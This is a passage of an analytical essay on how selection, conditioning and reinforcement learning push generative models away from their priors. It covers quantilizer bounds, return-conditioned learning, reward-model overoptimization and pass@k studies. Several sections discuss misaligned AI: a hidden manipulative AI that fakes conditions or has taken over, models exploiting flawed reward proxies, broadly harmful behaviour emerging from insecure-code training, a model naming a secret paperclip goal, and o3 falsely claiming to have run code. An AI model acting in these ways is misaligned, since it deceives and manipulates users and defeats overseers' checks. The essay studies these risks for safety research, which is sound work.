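Suppose a developer keeps the top 1/32 of the outputs in each round and retrains the model until it reproduces the distribution of the kept outputs exactly. Each surviving output becomes 32 times as likely. The second round keeps the top 1/32 of what is already the top 1/32 of the prior, which leaves the top 1/1024. After eight rounds, the share that remains is

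(1/32)^8 = 2^-40

so eight selections of 5 bits have added up to 40 bits.

If each round keeps 10,000 outputs, the developer draws 320,000 per round and 2.56 million in all. Collecting 10,000 examples from the top 2^-40 by rejection sampling would take about 10^16 draws. Training in rounds takes fewer draws for the same reason that checking after every five turns reduced the attempts needed in the corridor, where the attempts for each stage added up instead of multiplying.

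The distance from the original prior is still 40 bits. In each round, a quantilizer's harm bound is relative only to the model at the start of that round, so the bounds multiply. After eight rounds, the expected hidden harm can be up to 2^40 times that of the original prior. If a harmful action has the highest score, it could go from a prior probability of one in a billion to certainty within six rounds.

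*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* points out that new behavior may at least become common slowly, giving people time to notice it. Rounds of 5 bits leave them only a little time. Suppose the prior breaks a vase once in a million attempts and breaking vases scores highest. In a sample of 1,000 attempts, inspectors would expect about one broken vase after the second round and 33 after the third. After the fourth, every attempt could break one. Gradual change helps only if somebody inspects the outputs between rounds and can recognize the harm.

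The post also suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, for example half, from the original human records. A model that reproduced this mixture would give every human action at least half its original probability, so the divergence of the human distribution from the model's would be at most 1 bit. This keeps human behavior in the model's distribution, but it doesn't limit what the other half of the data can contain.

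Each round also needs a score that separates better outputs from worse ones. In the corridor, counting correct turns works, but a pass-or-fail score gives the first round nothing to select, as with best-of-n.

The score must also remain accurate on outputs that the prior rarely produced. If one output in a million is a fake that gets the top score, all the kept outputs are fakes after four rounds. Retraining on outputs without selecting among them would leave the model unchanged on average, so any average change comes from the scores, including their mistakes.

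A round must also keep enough outputs to preserve rare moves that later rounds will need. If a useful move appears on average in one of every 1,000 kept outputs and the developer keeps only 100, there is about a 90% chance that none of them contains it. Later rounds can then select it only if the model produces it for some other reason.

The calculation of 5 bits per round assumes that the retrained model copies the kept distribution exactly, but real networks generalize. Suppose the model in the corridor learns only how often each turn goes left or right, and treats the turns as independent. The top 1/32 of random routes have on average 27 correct turns out of 40, so after one round the model gets each turn right about 68% of the time. The probability of reaching the exit rises from one in 1.1 trillion to about one in 6.4 million, a factor of about 170,000 instead of the 32 that exact copying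 would give. After three rounds, about 15% of the routes reach the exit, so the fourth round keeps only routes that do.

Generalization halved the number of rounds here, but it also broke the cap of 32 per round, and it would do the same for a harmful combination of turns. The bound of 2^40 after eight rounds therefore holds only for exact copying.

### Two ways to leave the training distribution

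When people say that a model has left its training distribution, they may mean that it is many bits from the prior or that it is in a situation where the data never shaped its behavior. A model that has gone through eight successful rounds is 40 bits from the original prior, but it has trained on many routes to the exit. By contrast, an unchanged predictor asked for a 40-bit success may answer from a part of the model that no example ever corrected.

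In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post about inputs designed to fool neural networks, Zack M. Davis warns that a function can judge actions correctly on almost all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the guide for an enormous search. One example is a network trained to distinguish points on a sphere from points on a larger sphere around it, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, it made no errors in 10 million tests. Yet its boundary between the spheres was wrong along most of its axes, so some points on the spheres would still fool it. That result is consistent with an error rate of up to about three in 10 million, so a search that applies more than 22 bits of selection could return only errors.

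A commenter on the post claimed that sampling from a learned distribution amounts to optimization when the condition is unlikely enough. A critic replied that the training loss doesn't constrain what a model does under such a condition. The defender of the claim agreed that the method fails in practice, as it does for a model trained on random play of a video game. The critic then suggested that they disagreed mainly about whether "in theory" includes having already learned the distribution. That seems right, and the critic's objection matters more for anyone working with a real model.

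We can calculate how weak the constraint is. Training a predictor minimizes its average loss on the data, and the loss above the unavoidable minimum is the KL divergence of the data distribution from the model. For any event E, the divergence splits into three parts:

KL(data ‖ model) = KL for whether E happens
+ P(E) × KL(data given E ‖ model given E)
+ (1 − P(E)) × KL(data given not-E ‖ model given not-E)

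Suppose the model is perfect except in cases where E holds. Its excess loss is then P(E) times its divergence in those cases. If P(E) is 2^-40 and the divergence is 100 nats, the excess loss is 100 × 2^-40, or about 10^-10 nats. A divergence of 100 nats means the model typically gives the right behavior a probability e^100 times too small, but no developer would notice this error in the average loss. A training set of a billion examples has only about a 0.1% chance of containing even one case of E, so the error would usually not affect the training loss at all.

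By the same formula, if the excess loss is at most 0.01 nats, the best guarantee is that the divergence given E is at most 0.01/P(E). This bound is 0.32 nats for a 5-bit condition, about 10 nats for a 10-bit condition and 11 billion nats for a 40-bit one. Training data can therefore make the model accurate under mild conditioning, but under strong conditioning an unchanged model's accuracy depends on luck or generalization. Rounds of selection avoid part of the problem because each round's condition has a probability of 1/32 under the model used in that round.

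Even the count of bits may be wrong. If the true probability of E is 2^-40 and the model assigns it 2^-20, the error adds only about a millionth of a nat to the loss, but a user who reads the probability off the model would conclude that the goal takes 20 bits instead of 40.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, raises the related concern that failures too rare for random testing to find can become much more likely when a model's inputs change. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Conditioning on an improbable success is a deliberate input change of this kind.

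### The reply from generalization

Optimists answer that models often do well on requests that their training data can't have contained. An image model can draw a scene that nobody has drawn or photographed. Davis describes the optimistic case similarly, saying that image models don't leave the nostrils off faces and that language models put English adjectives in the right order although nobody programmed the rule. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* adds that an image model given a gibberish prompt still produces a normal-looking picture, and treats this as weak evidence that such models will at least behave predictably in new situations.

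This reply identifies a gap in the argument from the loss. The loss would permit a huge error after a rare condition, but the network uses the same weights for common and rare cases, so a change that ruined only the rare ones might be hard for it to represent. For example, a model that has learned how dogs look and how hats sit on heads can probably draw a dog in a hat even if it has never seen one.

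In the corridor, this can work when the labels record partial progress. Suppose a model trains on a million random routes, each labeled with its number of correct turns. The best route in the data probably has 34 or 35. Among the routes with k correct turns, each turn is correct in k/40 of them. If the model learns this rule, a user who asks for 40 correct turns will get the route to the exit, although no route in the data came close. If the label instead records only whether the walker got out, every label will almost certainly be "no", and the model will learn nothing about success.

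Even with the better labels, the data doesn't force the model to learn the rule k/40. A network could follow it up to 35, turn at random beyond that, and have the same training loss. Success depends on whether training favors the simple rule. The examples from image models support this kind of generalization, in which familiar parts combine in familiar ways. They are much weaker evidence that a model can supply a part it has never seen, such as a scientific idea that nobody has had.

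There is also some evidence that developers can correct a model on inputs that ordinary data doesn't cover. In *adversarial training*, they search for small changes to an image that make the network misclassify it, then train the network on the changed images with the right labels. Davis reports that after networks were trained this way on handwritten digits, it was hard to make them misclassify a digit without visible edits, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make it look like a 7 or a 4. When photographs were changed more heavily, the images that changed how such networks classified them also changed how people did. This supports the optimists, because the search supplies the rare examples that random data lacks.

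A commenter on the post objects that the method requires both a model of what the attacker may do and correct labels for whatever the search finds. For images, developers can limit the size of the change and assume the label stays the same. No comparable rule exists for plans, where the search may return a proposal that nobody knows how to judge.

### Asking for returns that are rare in the data

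*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) works out what outcome labels can guarantee. The task has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, and α is the probability that the recorded behavior achieves the return the user asks for.

They first assume unlimited data. If each step departs from a fixed, predictable rule with probability at most ε, the average return falls short of the request by at most

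ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a fully predictable world, ε is zero and the model achieves any return that has some probability in the data. With a little randomness, this is no longer guaranteed for rare returns. With 10 steps and ε at one in a million, the shortfall is at most 0.1 if one record in 1,000 has the requested return. If only one in a million has it, the bound is about 100, which guarantees nothing because the return can't exceed 10. Accidents are then about as common as the requested return, and luck may explain the successful records more than skill does.

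One of their examples shows that changing the target can't always fix this. Suppose people choose a good action 1% of the time and a bad action the other 99%. The good action succeeds 99% of the time and the bad one 1% of the time, so each accounts for half of all successes. A model that conditions on success therefore picks the good action only half the time and succeeds in 50% of cases, while always picking the good action would succeed in 99%. Changing the target doesn't help here because the only other target in the data is failure.

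With limited data, the learned model also falls short of the ideal conditioned one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound this second shortfall by

(C/α) × H² × √(2L)

where L is the excess training loss, C is the most by which the ideal model visits any situation more often than the data does, and α is now the smallest probability of the requested return from any situation. A rare request thus magnifies whatever error training has left. In their version for a dataset of N records, the part of the error that more data can remove shrinks only with the fourth root of N. To keep this part of the guarantee the same, each extra bit of rarity takes 16 times as much data, whereas rejection sampling takes only twice as many draws. This is what the proof requires and may be more than real training needs, since Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether the dependence on N is tight.

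The dependence on α is a real limit, as they show with a task whose rules have no randomness. The player first chooses between two branches. On the good branch, the rewarded action earns 1 point, but the recorded players take it only 10% of the time. On the bad branch, it earns 0.5 points, and they take it half the time. Earning 5 points takes five rewarded actions on the good branch, with probability 0.1^5, or ten on the bad branch, with probability 0.5^10. The second probability is almost 98 times the first, so a model asked for 5 points chooses the bad branch about 99% of the time.

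In a game of H steps, returns above H/2 are the only ones the bad branch cannot produce, and the recorded players achieve them with a probability of at most 10^-(H/2). For 20 steps, this bound is one in 10 billion, or about 33 bits. Low scores are also misleading evidence about how to get high ones, whereas in the corridor, routes with more correct turns were evidence about the perfect route. A network that generalizes from ordinary games to exceptional ones would learn to choose the bad branch.

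*Dynamic programming*, a family of methods that learn the value of each action from single steps and work backwards, avoids this problem. It needs data that contains each useful step, but not a complete successful game. It can also join the good first half of one record to the good second half of another. Training on outcome labels can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. Suppose some walkers start at the entrance and always fail in the second half, while others start halfway and always reach the exit. No walker from the entrance succeeds, so a model asked to succeed from there has no successful examples to imitate.

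Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point that moves around a plane and must find a goal in the center. The data came from random walks that drifted towards the top right. When the reward rose gradually near the goal, models trained on outcome labels did well, though not as well as the better of two dynamic programming methods. They had trouble when only the goal gave a reward. In the hardest version, a ring around the goal gave a negative reward, so most walks that reached the goal lost more points in the ring than they gained. The models never achieved a positive return in this version.

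On standard benchmarks, dynamic programming also outperformed outcome labels on most datasets, with the largest gaps in mazes where good performance required joining parts of different records. Outcome labels did better on a robot-hand task with only 25 fairly high-quality human demonstrations, where the simpler of the two dynamic programming methods was unstable. Dynamic programming recovered with 5,000 demonstrations. The experiments used only three random seeds per method, but the pattern fits the theory that labels work well when the data already contains returns close to the one the user wants.

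Copying only the best records, as Carey did in his quantilizer tests, amounts to a single round of selecting and retraining, and has a guarantee similar to that of training with outcome labels. But keeping the top 1% of 10,000 records leaves only 100 to learn from, while a model with outcome labels trains on all 10,000. The extra records help only if ordinary attempts contain useful information about exceptional ones, as they do in the corridor but not in the two-branch game.

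## What a model infers from an improbable success

In the two-branch game, a model asked for 5 points takes the bad branch because most 5-point games in its data came from there. Similarly, when an event has several possible explanations, a perfect conditioner favors whichever was most likely to lead to it, which may not be the one the user had in mind. Researchers who hope to use predictive models to do scientific work disagree about which explanation a very improbable success would favor.

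### Coins on a table

The earlier example of ten coins lying heads up on a table, a 1-in-1024 event if someone tossed them, shows how this works. Suppose you thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance that someone had arranged them that way. By Bayes' rule,

P(arranged | ten heads) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1024) ≈ 0.91

The odds that someone arranged the coins to show heads, rather than tossing them, start at 1 to 99. Each head doubles those odds, because an arranger always produces a head and a toss produces one only half the time. Arrangement becomes the more likely explanation at the seventh head, and after twenty heads in a row its probability is about 99.99%.

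Allowing for an arranger also lowers the number of bits. Under a prior that contains only fair tosses, conditioning on twenty heads takes 20 bits. If the prior includes a 1% chance of an arranger, it takes about 6.6 bits, and so would conditioning on a thousand heads. A user who reads this number off a model could mistake the condition for a mild one, even though the model now assigns almost no probability to a toss.

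### The likeliest way to meet a condition

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) points out that conditioning ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they serve a goal. A model asked for a lot of paperclips describes someone buying them in a store. In the post's time-travel example, you resolve to send your past self a note with a password, and to change the note if the password is wrong. A history in which the note has the right password is consistent, but so is one in which the note reads "Do not mess with time" and scares you into sending the same words back. The second history may be likelier.

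Language models can also infer unintended explanations. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider asking a model for a definitive textbook on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model might treat the title as an April Fools' joke or infer that someone made up the prompt. When they gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, as an article with that title probably would. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading, it produced text presented as a full solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt.

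More detail can rule out some explanations of a success. Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) describes a hypothetical interview with Alice, who calls herself the world's best alignment researcher and does well on a set of research tasks. She may be as good as she claims, an overconfident human who got lucky, or an AI with harmful goals that is playing along. Jermyn suggests adding that Alice has proved 132 theorems, which makes luck a poor explanation.

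But the theorems don't distinguish the good researcher from the harmful AI. Suppose the model first gives a probability of 90% to a human who would need luck to prove them, 9% to the good researcher and 1% to the harmful AI. If the researcher and the AI would each certainly prove the theorems and the other human almost never would, the researcher's probability rises to about 90% and the AI's to about 10%. The user has made the answer much more reliable on average, but has also made the harmful AI ten times as likely.

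### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the main danger with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 most likely came from top human players, but one in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. They expect the same shift in research, so a model asked for better work than people usually produce would predict what an AI would write. If the model gives some probability to that AI being misaligned (having goals its developers didn't intend), the user may get text written to manipulate readers.

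A model conditioned on a brilliant paper can infer that an AI probably wrote it, even if most papers by AIs aren't brilliant. Suppose AIs write 1% of the papers in some field, and one in 100 of their papers is brilliant, compared with one in 100,000 of the papers by humans. A brilliant paper then has a 91% chance of coming from an AI.

The predictor can be far less capable than the AI it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malicious superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust. The training data doesn't have to contain such an AI either, as long as the predictor can infer that one might exist.

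They also report that GPT-3.5 ended an article on the future of AI by stating that "an AI writer" had written it. This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because additional training may have taught the model to call itself an AI. When they asked for the author at the start of the article instead, the model answered "Sophia".

### A limit on how much to ask for

The argument becomes more precise and more pessimistic if the model assigns some probability to a manipulative AI already existing in secret. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), by james.lucassen and evhub (Hubinger's forum name), assumes that such an AI wants to influence whoever reads the model's predictions and can foresee and fulfill any condition they might set. If the condition has probability x in a world without the AI, conditioning on it multiplies the odds that the AI exists by 1/x.

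| Bits the condition takes without a hidden AI | Chance of a hidden AI, if the prior is one in a million | Chance of a hidden AI, if the prior is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 20 | 51% | 99.99% |
| 30 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

A hidden AI becomes the more likely explanation once the condition is less probable than the AI's prior probability. If m is the model's prior probability that such an AI exists, this happens at about log2(1/m) bits. Hubinger and colleagues treat this threshold as the lowest probability a condition can safely have. The limit depends on the model's beliefs, which the user may not know. The user also can't remove it by telling the model that no such AI exists, because a prompt supplies only observations, such as news reports, and a capable AI could have arranged those.

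The same formula shows when it is better to ask a model how a plan turned out than to carry it out. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of success, and a prediction is useful whenever no hidden AI is behind it. Conditioning on success then gives a useful prediction 91% of the time if m is 1%, 47% if m is 10%, and 9% if m is 50%, which is slightly worse than the 10% chance from carrying out the plan. The comparison assumes the real world contains no hidden AI, because both options fail if it does.

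Splitting a hard request can help. Suppose a plan has two independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success, and m is 10%. Conditioning on both steps succeeding at once gives a useful prediction about 8% of the time. If the user conditions on each step separately and the two predictions are independent, both are useful about 22% of the time. But the user can't simply include the first result in the second request because, according to Hubinger and colleagues, a world in which a year of research appears overnight is even less likely than one in which it takes a year.

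### Conditions that make a harmful author less likely

The opposing view is that some conditions can lower the chance of a harmful author by more than their improbability raises it. The earlier example of weather that helps to elect supporters of strict AI regulation was meant to work this way. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a disaster that destroys chip factories, a long slump in AI research, or even a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. In Jermyn's version, humanity bans research into more capable AI in the year 2000, spends 2% of its income on alignment, and publishes a textbook with the solution in the year 4000.

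A commenter on Jermyn's post objects that a world like this is so unlikely to arise from the present that most of its probability may come from a different past, in which a deceptive AI has already taken over. Another participant asks why that would be more likely than humans doing something strange, given that the model learned its prior from real data.

The answer depends on a comparison that holds for any condition C:

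C makes a harmful author less likely if P(C | harmful author) < P(C | no harmful author)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a harmful AI before the research is finished. A disaster at the chip factories, which has a 1% chance of happening, would reduce this to 1%. If the prior probability of a hidden AI that can fake any disaster is one in a million, conditioning on the disaster raises it to only about one in 10,000, and the total risk falls from 50% to about 1%. If that prior is 1%, conditioning on the disaster raises it to about 50%, and the total risk stays at about 50%.

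The optimists are therefore right about conditions that prevent harmful AIs and that no existing AI would be likely to fake. The pessimists are right when the harmful explanation, weighted by its chance of meeting the condition, is more probable than all the harmless ways of meeting it combined, including any the user hasn't thought of. Hubinger and colleagues mention that a model asked for remarkably good alignment research might simply infer a world where the field is further along, which would limit how strange its predictions become.

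Hubinger and colleagues propose other remedies. Training only on older data lowers the prior probability of a hidden AI, but gives up newer data. Removing AI-written text could teach a model never to predict an AI author, although an AI could still influence what humans write. Conditioning on a safer way of building AI makes a harmless AI author more likely, but requires some idea of what that safer way is. They also recommend that users try increasingly unlikely conditions and stop when the answers no longer improve, since going further adds risk without benefit. Even with all these remedies, they expect conditioning to be safe only for work that some conceivable group of humans could do without AI.

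### What a hidden AI would have to foresee

The strict limit on bits assumes that a hidden AI can meet any condition with a probability of nearly 1. Jermyn questions this in a comment on the strategy post. If the AI has to guess the condition and succeeds with probability p, the odds that such an AI exists change by a factor of p/x instead of 1/x. If p is one in 1,000, the user can use about ten more bits. Jermyn suggests keeping p low by choosing at random among many conditions that would serve equally well.

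james.lucassen replies that random choice gains nothing over a less specific condition. Suppose four events would each be helpful, only one of them can happen, and each has a probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, a hidden AI that knows the list guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so its odds double. If the user instead conditions on "one of the four happened", which has a probability of 1/2, the AI can always comply, and its odds also double. Jermyn accepts this and concludes that users should choose the least specific condition that achieves their purpose. james.lucassen would still want a proof before giving up on randomizing.

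The reply works for an AI that knows the list, but an AI that couldn't foresee it would have a low p even for the less specific condition. Jermyn's original doubt is therefore still reasonable for unusual conditions.

Jermyn's doubt weakens the case that a secret manipulator explains strange events, but not the case that an AI is the most likely author of superhuman work. An AI that does brilliant research for its own reasons meets the condition "someone published brilliant research" without having to foresee it, just as a chess program can play a strong game without foreseeing that someone will ask for one.

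### Whether trained models still infer an author

Both sides assume that the model is a predictor, but developers usually follow prediction training with reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues showed that the ideal result of such training with a KL penalty is a conditioned version of the original model. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that real training comes close to this. Training could instead turn the machinery that the model uses to predict goal-directed people into goals of the model's own.

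Even if training produces a conditioned predictor, the reward may not show which condition the predictor has learned. A reward for showing a cat on camera corresponds to a clear condition, but a reward for helpful answers fits "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well.

More recent evidence suggests that trained models do make inferences about authors. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that additional training mainly selects and refines one of the many characters a model learned to imitate from its data. On their account, training a model to give a certain answer makes it behave more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

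Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The same training did not have this broad effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. We would expect this difference if the models were inferring something about the code's author, since writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice. In a related case, a model trained to use outdated names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as if writing in the 19th century.

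The prior also seems to matter. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of harmful AI behavior to a model's original training data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behavior made it behave better. When the start of a reply by Claude Opus 4 referred to a secret goal, the model went on to name paperclips as the goal. Marks and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the model's later training encouraged this goal, which is common in stories about AI takeover.

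These results support the pessimists' claim that models infer who would produce an output, but the characters they infer are familiar types. The results don't show that a model asked for a scientific breakthrough would infer that a hidden AI produced it.

Some behavior also fits the account poorly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model trying and failing to portray a consistent character. This explanation may be true, but it makes their account harder to refute.

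The evidence is thinnest for models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. The insecure-code and bird-name experiments used a different kind of training, which taught models a narrow habit. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that had a lot of this reinforcement learning, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. That looks like a leftover from text by human authors, but it doesn't show what determines the model's choices on a long task. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model can have goals that don't belong to any character it portrays, and how this might change with further training. If such goals exist, a user couldn't remove them by choosing a better condition.

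## Whether training reaches what sampling could not

Researchers also disagree about what amortization adds to a model. Some think training only makes rare successes common. A model that used to solve a problem once in 500 attempts might now solve it half the time, but it solves nothing that the original model couldn't have solved in a realistic number of samples. Others think training can produce behavior that no realistic number of samples from the original model would contain. If the first group is right, training is less dangerous than it looks, but it can't provide the 40 bits that would have taken too many samples to get by sampling.

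### Two ways to optimize against the same scorer

The first careful comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning came from research on chatbots trained on human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer can optimize against an imperfect reward model before true quality falls. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then used either best-of-n or reinforcement learning to optimize a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

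They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes the damage from exploiting the proxy's errors. Both values differ between methods, and β is smaller for larger proxies.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain disappears at twice the peak's d, or four times its divergence. If the peak came at 3 nats (about 54 draws), the gain would disappear at 12 nats (about 440,000 draws). For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

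Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence from the original model than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the original model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the model left by the previous step, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

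Some of this divergence may not improve the score. Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with a phrase that the original model used once in 1,000 answers. That adds about 10 bits of divergence even if the phrase has no effect on the score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A model can diverge from the original much more than its successes require, so a large divergence doesn't show that the original rarely succeeded.

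Comparing the methods by proxy score instead made the results look more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score peaked higher. This is modest evidence that training can do better than selection with the same scorer. It doesn't show that the samples lacked good answers, because best-of-n may have drawn them and then picked flawed answers that the proxy scored higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

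Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In one version, they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the training pairs. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, which is 8.4 nats. Producing and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours. Most of their reinforcement learning runs stayed below 150 on their divergence scale.

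Coste and colleagues point out that the two scales aren't comparable. They estimated the divergence for reinforcement learning as half the average *squared* log-ratio. If they applied this formula to whole answers, a reading of 150 means a true divergence of at most 17 nats. To reach that limit, best-of-n would need around 90 million draws per prompt, or about 5 million GPU hours for the same 1,000 prompts. Training can reach distances that are impractical for sampling, but the extra distance doesn't necessarily improve the answers.

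Their main experiment replaced the single reward model with five. One version used the lowest of the five scores, and another subtracted a penalty when the five disagreed. Both prevented overoptimization for best-of-n but only reduced it for reinforcement learning, where preventing it also required a small KL penalty. Taking the lowest score fails only when all five models score the same answer too high. So training seems to have reached such answers when 12,500 draws had not. This supports the second view, though for bad behavior rather than good.

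### Imitating the best of eight

The first view describes the work of Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) very well. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, they trained a model to write, in a single draw, the kind of answer that best-of-8 would have selected. In theory, best-of-8 beats a fresh draw 8 times out of 9 (89%), at a distance of about 1.7 bits.

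The base model was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and the tasks were dialogue and summarizing posts. Training only on the best of eight answers improved the model very little. A second method trained the model to match the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst answers to each prompt under best-of-8. The model learned more from the same data this way, but it could match the ratio while making both answers less likely, and its answers tended to become very long. Gui and colleagues combined the two methods, so that the first kept the probability of the best answers high.

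On the dialogue task, the combined method beat the base model about 85% of the time. Of all the trained models, it came closest to real best-of-8 in its balance of win rate and estimated divergence. Two standard methods of preference training could reach a similar win rate, but with much larger side effects, such as nearly doubling the average length of an answer. The estimated divergence didn't reflect this change in length well, which is another reason to be careful with the estimate.

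Drawing eight samples for each of about 107,000 training dialogues takes about 850,000 draws, and the trained model then saves seven draws per answer. Leaving aside the computation for the training itself, the method recovers those draws after about 120,000 answers. But eight draws are few enough to sample directly, so the experiment shows that training can reduce the draws needed to meet a mild condition, not what happens with a strong one. The win rates also can't reveal overoptimization, because the same reward model ranked the training answers and scored the results.

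### Giving the untrained model more attempts

The dispute became sharper with reasoning models, which learn to work through mathematics or programming problems at length by reinforcement learning, with a program checking their final answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models can solve problems that their base models can't. It measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

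Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems in one attempt. After training, it solves 60 of them half the time and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30% of the problems on average, compared with 2% for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99% of the problems and the trained model solves 60%.

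Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on some mathematics tests and 1,024 on others. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

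They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two tests.

| Training steps | New competition problems, 1 attempt | Same, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | Same, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
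| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the competition problems, the model became more reliable but could solve a narrower range of problems. The results are less clear on MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems. Yue and colleagues trained models with six different algorithms, and at 256 attempts each one solved between one and six more problems than the base model. The difference may be noise, but it doesn't fit the claim that base models do better on every test.

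The lists of solved problems are better evidence. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school math contest, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model missed.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 attempts could include a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They set aside one ambiguous case and found valid reasoning for five of the other six problems.

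The training procedure helps explain these results. Each step used 128 problems and eight attempts at each, so 450 steps gave the model about 230 attempts at each of the 2,000 training problems, close to the 256 used in the test. If the base model had a one-in-a-million chance of solving some problem on each attempt, 230 attempts would have had about a 0.02% chance of producing a solution. To learn to solve that problem, the model would almost certainly have had to generalize from others.

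Training on a stronger model's solutions avoids this limit. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and it clearly outperformed its own base model however many attempts each was given. Its training data already contained DeepSeek-R1's successful solutions, so it didn't have to produce them by sampling.

ProRL (2025), by contrast, reports gains beyond the base model. Both results can be right. Selecting and retraining in rounds reached 40 bits although no single round found anything rarer than 5 bits, and reinforcement learning could build up gains in the same way if easier problems prepared the model for harder ones. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model, but in their longest run, additional steps reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

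### Sharpening the base model without training it

If training only concentrates a model on what it already does well, a good enough sampler should get the same results from the untrained model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this idea. They raised the probability of every complete answer to a power and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

new probability of x = p(x)^α / Z

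With α above 1, likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones less likely. This differs from the usual low-temperature setting, which sharpens the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) separately. Suppose one possible answer starts with A and has a probability of 0.4, while two others start with B and have a probability of 0.3 each. With α = 4, sharpening complete answers gives A a probability of about 61%, because the most likely answer starts with A. Sharpening the first token alone gives A only about 16%, because B is the more likely first token, with a total probability of 0.6.

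Nobody can calculate Z for long texts, so Karan and Du use the *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, which needs only ratios of probabilities. It picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and decides at random whether to keep the new version, with better odds if the base model assigns it a higher probability. They repeat this as the draft grows block by block. With enough repetitions the drafts follow the sharpened distribution, but the number needed can grow exponentially with length.

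Karan and Du tried the method on three small models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and compared it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They report that sampling nearly matched the trained models on MATH500 and beat them on a programming test and on general questions. It also kept its advantage over the trained models when both had several attempts. The method doesn't use a reward or a checker, so if these results hold widely, much of what reinforcement learning achieves was already in the base model's probabilities.

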